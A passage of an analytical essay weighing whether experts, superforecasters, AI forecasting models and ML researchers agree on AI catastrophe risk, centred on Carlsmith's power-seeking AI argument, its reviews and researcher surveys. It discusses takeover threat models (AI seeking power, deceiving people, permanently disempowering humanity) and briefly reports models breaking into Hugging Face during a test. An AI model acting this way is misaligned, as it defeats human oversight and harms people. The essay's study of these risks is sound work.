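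The same critic complained that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left no suitable option for anyone who expected less progress. This objection matters less than it did in 2025, because AI has kept improving faster than most forecasters expected.

### Where experts and superforecasters agree

FRI also asked about a much smaller disaster, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

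Superforecasters clearly don't think AI is harmless. But an accident that kills 50 people is far smaller than a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Agreement about such accidents supports the attention version of the recruiting claim but provides little evidence about the high-estimate version.

Comparing each group's medians helps locate the disagreement. Any catastrophe would also count as a harm event, so dividing the catastrophe median by the harm median gives a rough idea of how often each group expects serious harm by 2050 to include a catastrophe. The result is about one time in 31 for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. Some panelists expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before anything worse could happen, which would be a good reason for a low number if governments do react that way.

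The superforecasters expected harm from AI, but in the eighth wave (April and May 2026), about 70% of them still predicted that it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Given these figures, someone choosing which catastrophe to work on preventing could reasonably pick AI. This is some support for the action version, though FRI did not ask the panelists what they would do.

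### Whether the old gap has narrowed

The gap is certainly smaller than it was in the tournament.

| AI catastrophe | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, asked in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| By 2030, asked in 2026 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
| By 2100, asked in 2022 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| By 2100, asked in 2026 | 5% | 2.4% | 2 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates for 2100 shrank by about 7.3 percentage points. Almost all of this came from the experts, whose estimate fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' rose by only 0.3 points. The two surveys had largely different experts, so the fall doesn't show that anyone became less worried. The simplest explanation is that the tournament's experts were unusually worried, as we would expect given their links to effective altruism.

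A defender of the convergence claim could reply that the new experts are less worried because they know less about the arguments. A leading economist, for example, may never have read a paper on how an AI system could escape control. This is possible, and surveys of machine learning researchers provide relevant evidence. FRI could also ask the AI experts from 2022 the ninth wave's questions, which would show whether experts have changed their minds or the results differ because different people were surveyed.

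For 2030, it was the superforecasters whose median changed. It rose from one in 10,000 in 2022 to one in 1,000, although only half as much time remains for the catastrophe to happen. But it is doubtful that anyone can reliably tell such small risks apart, and some of the superforecasters may be different people from those in the 2022 group.

The eighth wave allows a cleaner comparison, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in 2025 and again nine months later. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average expectation for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. This roughly halved the gap between the groups, and a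 change of membership can't explain it. Most individuals moved by less than one level.

In the first three waves, superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%. By the eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

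Superforecasters therefore now expect AI to advance as fast as the experts expect, but their estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is still close to what it was in 2022.

The two groups may be slowly converging on roughly 2% to 5% by 2100, which is high if the threshold is 1% and low if it is 10%. Any convergence would not be fully independent, because FRI publishes the medians from each wave and panelists can read them before the next. The medians also don't show how widely the experts disagree. In an early wave, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

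Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who advises LEAP, values the panel highly but excludes existential risk from his praise of forecasting. He co-wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. If its argument is right, even full agreement on 2% or 5% would be better evidence about the forecasters than about AI.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AI models can now answer the same questions. In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes and smaller disasters. The models are those with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

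In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median of the models' four forecasts from 10 September put the chance of a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the LEAP experts' and nearly seven times the superforecasters'. The models' forecast for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was also higher, at 19% compared with the experts' 10%.

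The AI models' forecasts differ from each other. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, which is below the LEAP experts' median, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The models' estimates are higher overall than the human experts', which seems to support the view that good reasoning leads to worry about AI, but the disagreement among the models weakens that support.

The forecasts also change over time. A few weeks after the launch, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quoted an AI catastrophe figure of less than 5% for 2050. Timing also makes it harder to compare the models with people. LEAP's panelists answered before late July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The models answered afterwards, so some of the difference may be due to the news. FRI could check this by asking the panel the question again.

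### How good the AI forecasters are

The case for taking the dashboard seriously starts with the finding stated in the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is FRI's own test of AI and human forecasters. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the test compares ever-improving models with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that the human forecasts have not been updated.

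The objection doesn't apply to a contest against live opponents. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 AI forecasters took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on world events. There is now little doubt about their skill on ordinary short-range questions.

AI models may be less reliable at forecasting AI catastrophe, which depends on conditions such as which systems companies build and how governments respond. Alexander reports that when FRI tested models in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

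### Why the models are not independent witnesses

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including nearly everything people have written about AI risk. This includes Yudkowsky's essays, the replies to them, thousands of forum posts and news reports about what experts believe. A model that gives an estimate of 6% may have weighed the arguments well, or it may have blended the numbers people have already published. In either case, its estimate is not independent of the views it learned from.

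On ordinary questions this hardly matters, because the outcome soon shows whether a forecast was any good. Even there, it can be hard to tell whether a forecaster used their own judgement or borrowed someone else's. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, including the median superforecaster, had reliably beaten the price they were given. The result is no reason to prefer human forecasters to AI models, but it does mean that a forecaster could score well on those questions by repeating the market price. Nobody can make a similar check on a forecast for 2100.

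AI models and human forecasters tend to make the same mistake about AI progress, which suggests that their forecasts are not independent. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI had solved one by November.

The four models are also not independent of each other. They come from two companies and were trained on much of the same text. By the formula for correlated judges, if the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With four models and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, that number is about 1.2. Adding a hundred more models with the same correlation would raise it only to about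 1.25.

Companies also train their models in how to discuss sensitive subjects, which may push the models' estimates up or down. But these estimates don't simply match the makers' opinions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The estimate from Anthropic's Opus 5 was only 1.5% for a less extreme event by 2050.

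A better test would need a model trained on text with all discussion of AI risk removed. Researchers could confirm that the model still forecasts elections and prices well, then give it plain facts about how AI systems work and who is building them. A high risk estimate from that model would be much stronger evidence for the convergence claim than anything on the dashboard. Filtering the text would be difficult because stories about dangerous machines are much older than the field of AI safety.

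Harford points out that the dashboard has the advantage of including smaller losses of life and money, which people can observe and which may tell us something about the larger risks. Within a few years, we should know whether the models' forecasts of these losses were accurate. But LEAP's experts and superforecasters already broadly agree about smaller disasters, and accurate forecasts of them would not show how often a small disaster grows into a catastrophe.

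## One written argument judged by philosophers, researchers and superforecasters

Skilled readers can also disagree about a single text. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the case for worry in six premises and gives a probability for each. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers for their own probabilities and later paid for a group of superforecasters to give theirs.

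### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Such a system might try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His premises, all about the period up to 2070, are roughly these:

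1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
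6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six are true is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Unlike the tournament's extinction estimates, the report's estimate of about 5% includes futures in which most people survive under AI control.

His best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

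### Twelve reviews

Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) presented the first reviews in December 2021, and others followed until 2023. Twelve are public, and an economist who studies AI declined to publish a thirteenth. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI progress, Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance, and Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote up his review as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) as less steeped in the AI debate. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

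The columns follow the order of the premises, and the last one gives each person's overall estimate. All figures are percentages.

| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
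| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none given | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
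| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The reviewers' overall estimates don't always match the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. He worried that splitting the argument into steps had made the result too low, and he argued for deferring a little to pessimists. The computer scientist may have misunderstood the last premise.

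The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, and the median is just under 3%. Eight of the twelve reviewers gave high estimates if "high" means at least 1%, but only four did if it means at least 10%. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so these proportions are weak evidence about skilled readers in general. The reviews weren't fully independent, since later reviewers could read earlier ones, and Lifland's refers to Soares's. But every reviewer had read a long and careful case for concern, and they still disagreed about whether catastrophe was likely or almost impossible.

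### How modest disagreements multiply

A reader who halves each of Carlsmith's six probabilities lowers the overall estimate by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, from 5.1% to 0.08%. Another reader who instead halves the chance that each premise is false, for example from 35% to 17.5% for the first premise, raises the estimate to 29%, about 365 times the first reader's.

Lifland's overall estimate is 74 times Garfinkel's, though they differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise and by a factor of about two on average. If they discussed only one premise, they might reasonably think they nearly agreed.

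Wallace, Garfinkel, the software engineer and Aschenbrenner all put the total probability between 0.4% and 2%, but each gave their lowest probability to a different premise. Wallace doubted that anyone could build the AI systems in question by 2070. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI that does not seek power. The software engineer expected early accidents to prompt corrections before the damage reached $1 trillion, and Aschenbrenner thought people could contain the damage.

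They also rejected each other's main reasons. The software engineer gave the first premise a 90% chance, and Wallace gave the fourth 95%. Multiplying the highest probabilities that any of these four sceptics gave to each premise produces 37%. This is only an illustration, because someone's probability for a later premise depends on how they imagine the earlier ones coming true. Still, it shows that a cluster of low estimates can be weak evidence for any particular reason to be unworried. The same is true of high estimates and any particular danger.

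Thorstad's estimate is an exception to the pattern of small differences. Almost all of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from the third and fifth premises, where his probabilities were lower by factors of 400 and 80. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. He later returned to his doubt about instrumental convergence in a paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

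### The superforecasters' estimates

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, including some it classed as AI experts, to review the same report. The forecasters first worked alone, giving probabilities and written reasons. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge each other and where other superforecasters could add forecasts. Everyone had a last chance to revise in May 2023, and the published figures are the medians of the final forecasts.

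The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's original numbers and with the medians of the twelve reviewers, leaving out missing answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible by 2070 | 65% | 70% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Hard to align | 40% | 65% | 58% | 0.7 |
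| $1 trillion damage | 65% | 73% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 57% | 5% | 8 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 3% | 1% | 5 |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises, that such systems would be possible, tempting to build and hard to make safe. Multiplying those three probabilities gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. They gave much lower probabilities than he did to the last three premises, and the fifth accounts for more of that gap than the fourth and sixth combined.

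Multiplying the first four numbers gives the chance that power-seeking AI does at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070, which is about 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. They therefore gave similar odds of a disaster several times as costly as Hurricane Katrina. But the chance that such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe is 38% by his numbers and 2% by theirs. Experts and superforecasters on FRI's monthly panel similarly agreed much more about AI accidents than about catastrophes when they were surveyed later.

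The sixth premise is that it would be a catastrophe for AI to take permanent control. Whether this is true depends partly on what the AI would do with the world and partly on what makes a future good. Carlsmith regards the question as largely a matter of ethics, and was less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. That is reasonable, but it makes little difference to the disagreement. Replacing the forecasters' median of 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

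Progress in AI since 2023 wouldn't eliminate the gap between these estimates either. If we treat the first two premises as already true and keep the other numbers the same, Carlsmith's original total rises to 10% and the superforecasters' product to 0.3%. Wallace's total rises from 2% to 21%, because most of his doubt was about timing.

### Whether people could contain the damage

Aschenbrenner's review gives one of the fullest defences of a low estimate for the fifth premise. He argues that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that competition keeps them in check. His example is China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. A dangerous AI system would likewise face rival systems, including ones built for defence. Governments could also cut off its supply of computer chips or bomb its data centres.

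In replies that appear beside these points, Carlsmith said he was not assuming that a single system would take over. He noted that humans compete with each other all the time, yet chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a whole. He added that if nobody knew how to make APS systems safe, the rival systems would be unsafe too, and people who relied on them for protection would have to give them more power.

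Aschenbrenner came to think that the danger depended on either many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for years or one system improving extremely suddenly, both more specific than the report's general argument. He said that research into those two possibilities could substantially change his estimate. Carlsmith thought neither was necessary for the danger to arise. Close reading had helped them find a central point of disagreement, but the written exchange ends without agreement on it.

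Soares disputed the same premise from the other side. He thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do $1 trillion of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so the world might never get a useful warning. Even if a warning came, he expected people to waste it, as he thought they had with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents. He expected research bans and intense international cooperation if a rogue AI killed 50 million people.

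Aschenbrenner and Soares read the same pages but treated different events as the relevant precedent. Neither made an obvious error of logic, and they could not learn from a course on probability whether a rogue AI is more like China or a virus.

### The objection to multiplying six numbers

Soares also objected to the method, arguing that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near 50%, so an argument with *n* steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever it is about. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the multi-step format. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

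People can also fail to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. For example, if governments respond badly to AI in general, both $1 trillion of damage and a permanent loss of power become more likely. Someone who assumes the damage has happened should therefore raise their estimate of a permanent loss of power. If they don't, their overall estimate of the risk will be too low.

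Carlsmith had raised both problems in his report. In an appendix, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, slightly lower than his six-step estimate, but if the objection is right, using fewer steps should have raised it. This is a weak test because he already knew his six-step answer and was trying to be consistent. Soares got 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

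Carlsmith's main answer was that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who estimated the probability of that in a single step would probably put it too high. The task is to find the steps an argument actually has. He thought reasonable people could be separately uncertain about whether powerful AI will arrive, whether it will be hard to make safe and whether people will fail to cope.

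Soares argued, like the worried side in the 2023 debate, that survival also requires several conditions, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three, so one must also assign a probability to the claim that it needs them.

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises is false, for example if someone releases a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith accepted that this made his total a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they made up half, his original estimate would only double, to about 10%.

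Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether multiplying had given them a different answer than they would otherwise have chosen. Their median overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their medians for each step. This gap doesn't show that working through the steps skewed their estimates, because multiplying the medians need not give the median overall estimate. Even the 1% is well below Carlsmith's 5%.

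The format exaggerates differences in temperament. To reach an overall estimate of 50%, a person has to give the six premises an average of about 89%, and some people are much more comfortable than others writing down numbers that high. But the format can't be the whole reason the reviewers disagreed, since they all saw the same premises.

### What changed after people read it

Readers' estimates were not close to each other after they read the report. The published reviews don't include estimates from before reading, so they can't show whether the report moved readers closer together.

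The best-documented change of mind is Carlsmith's own. His estimate at least doubled between April 2021 and May 2022. In his replies to Soares, he had said he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because a system able to do $1 trillion of damage might well be able to do far more. Soares's criticism may have contributed to the increase, though Carlsmith had other reasons to reconsider in a year of rapid AI progress. He had also warned in the report that he and the friends and colleagues with whom he mostly discussed AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it.

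Carlsmith changed his view less when the superforecasters disagreed with him. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. But he accepted that their lower numbers should make him at least somewhat less confident, since higher numbers would have made him more confident. He added that good forecasters may be best at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, a skill that may not show in their written reasons.

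Reading the same argument won't necessarily lead people to agree. A reader can understand an argument, add nothing to it and find no mistake in it, and still reasonably give one step half the probability that another reader does. Recruiters who assign Carlsmith's report can expect better-informed discussion, and perhaps a few students who want to work on the step they find most doubtful. They can also expect some careful students to finish it with an estimate below 1%, as four of the twelve reviewers did.

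## AI researchers and their familiarity with the arguments

Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the case for concern, but many people who build AI systems probably haven't. A defender of the convergence claim could attribute their doubts to this unfamiliarity. If that explanation is right, researchers who know little about AI safety should give lower estimates than those who know a lot, and they should become more worried as they learn about it.

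### The surveys of machine learning authors

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. Nearly every respondent answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

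| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A minority of very high answers raised the means. All three medians count as high under the 1% threshold, but the researchers had not converged. On the first wording, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

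The second question covers fewer outcomes than the first, because AI could also destroy humanity while people remained in control of it, for example in a war. The answers to it should therefore have been lower, but they were higher. The means differ by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made disaster easier to imagine.

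Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. In the researchers' combined forecast, machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not have an even chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although these are nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the usual way.

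In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace doubts that the researchers' real estimate is much lower than the 5% they reported, because someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the researchers thought carefully to arrive at 5%.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of that probability was for literal extinction.

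### The newest round

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth survey. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, from 1,489 answers. The results came out in September 2026, but the survey dates from December 2024, so even the newest figures in the series are two years old.

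Opinion may have changed much less than the apparent doubling of the median suggests. Because people favour round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. In 2023 that share was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording. The mean across all three wordings that year was about 16.6%, not far below 18%. SMARTmania doesn't specify which wording produced the new figures, and the 2023 median was already 10% for one of the wordings.

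NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in another survey, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gave a 10% chance that, without more safeguards, AI would kill over a million people or cause over $100 billion in losses within five years. Such an event is much closer to the accidents that experts and superforecasters on FRI's panel agreed about than to extinction.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers without asking them for probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. The poll supports the claim that skilled reasoners agree AI risk deserves attention, but it doesn't show how probable they think the danger is, since someone who finds a danger very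 plausible might put it at 5% or 50%.

### Who answers the surveys

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Response rates this low could distort the results if worried people are more likely to reply. If 30% of all AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and they were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer, they would make up 46% of the respondents, about the share that the 2023 survey found.

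AI Impacts tried to keep sceptics from opting out of its survey by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Some sceptics may still have ignored the invitation. Of the 12 people who explained in 2024 why they didn't want to take part, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

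Respondents reported how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their answers provide the best check on whether worried researchers were overrepresented. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were afraid of AI, so an excess of worried respondents can't be the main reason for the 5% median.

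Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as the whole group. This counts against the idea that doubters just haven't met the arguments, since in that case their median should have been much lower. According to AI Impacts, those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers". More thought may go with a little more worry among AI researchers, but most of their disagreement must have other causes.

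A 5% estimate from someone who can't remember thinking about the question may reflect only a feeling that disaster is unlikely but possible. Such an answer is fairly independent of the AI safety community, but it isn't a conclusion the person reached by reasoning well.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the study.

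Their opinions formed two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people tended to believe that future AI would have no goals of its own, that anyone could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped. Since 43% agreed that the risks were overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

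Participants also rated how well they knew eight technical terms. For each term, the table shows the share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Term | Share unfamiliar with it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
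| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

(The eighth term, machine learning algorithms, was familiar to everyone.)

The least concerned participants knew the least about AI safety terms. Of the participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

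The evidence for this is weak. Only about 26 people knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is about four people, and three more would have raised it to 27%. Field concludes that unfamiliarity is strongly linked to low concern, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

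Knowing a term is also different from knowing the argument behind it. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. At least 14% therefore accepted the idea while being unfamiliar with the term.

### Three explanations for the correlation

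The correlation between familiarity with AI safety and concern about AI could have arisen in three ways. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned. Concern may lead people to learn about it, as when a researcher alarmed by a new model starts reading about alignment. Or the field may recruit people who are already both concerned and familiar with the subject. For example, a student may pick up worry about AI and the vocabulary of AI safety from friends, then join a safety fellowship that looks for these traits. Only the first explanation supports the claim that doubters would worry more if they knew the arguments.

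The third could account for most of the correlation by itself. The safety researchers' average answers to Field's nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, about 1.7 points below everyone else's. Suppose that they made up 8% of respondents and scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on knowledge of instrumental convergence, which Field measured from 0 to 4. With standard deviations of about 1.2 for agreement and 1.4 for knowledge, the differences between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge and agreement were uncorrelated within each group. Field could test this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

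Views also differ by workplace among people who all know the technology well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have seen evidence that academics hadn't, or people who expect explosive progress may be more likely to join those companies.

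Field's survey included an experiment that could have isolated the first explanation. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. The first was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The second was an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI. The third came from *Situational Awareness* by Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's less worried reviewers. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

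Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Field thinks people may have been defensive. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a subtle effect. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a comparison of final answers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one point on the five-point scale, and few people change their view of the future by that much in under five minutes. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading would be more sensitive.

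Some readers understood the argument and rejected it. One objected that Aschenbrenner's kind of reasoning, which extends a trend in computing power until machines match people, had failed before. A recruiter couldn't change that reader's mind by explaining the argument again. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate similarly knew the arguments and remained unconvinced after a median of 80 hours' work.

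Sceptics can also make the opposite argument from familiarity, that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. In Field's survey, the safety researchers knew some machine learning concepts less well than the other experts did, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. Many AI researchers also attribute such worries to misunderstanding. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

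Both sides make the same inference from a gap in the other's knowledge, and the survey doesn't give either side much support. Seven or so people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent safety researchers. They may have been younger than the academics or trained on newer methods. Markov random fields also have little to do with whether a highly capable AI would resist being switched off.

### An audience at Harvard

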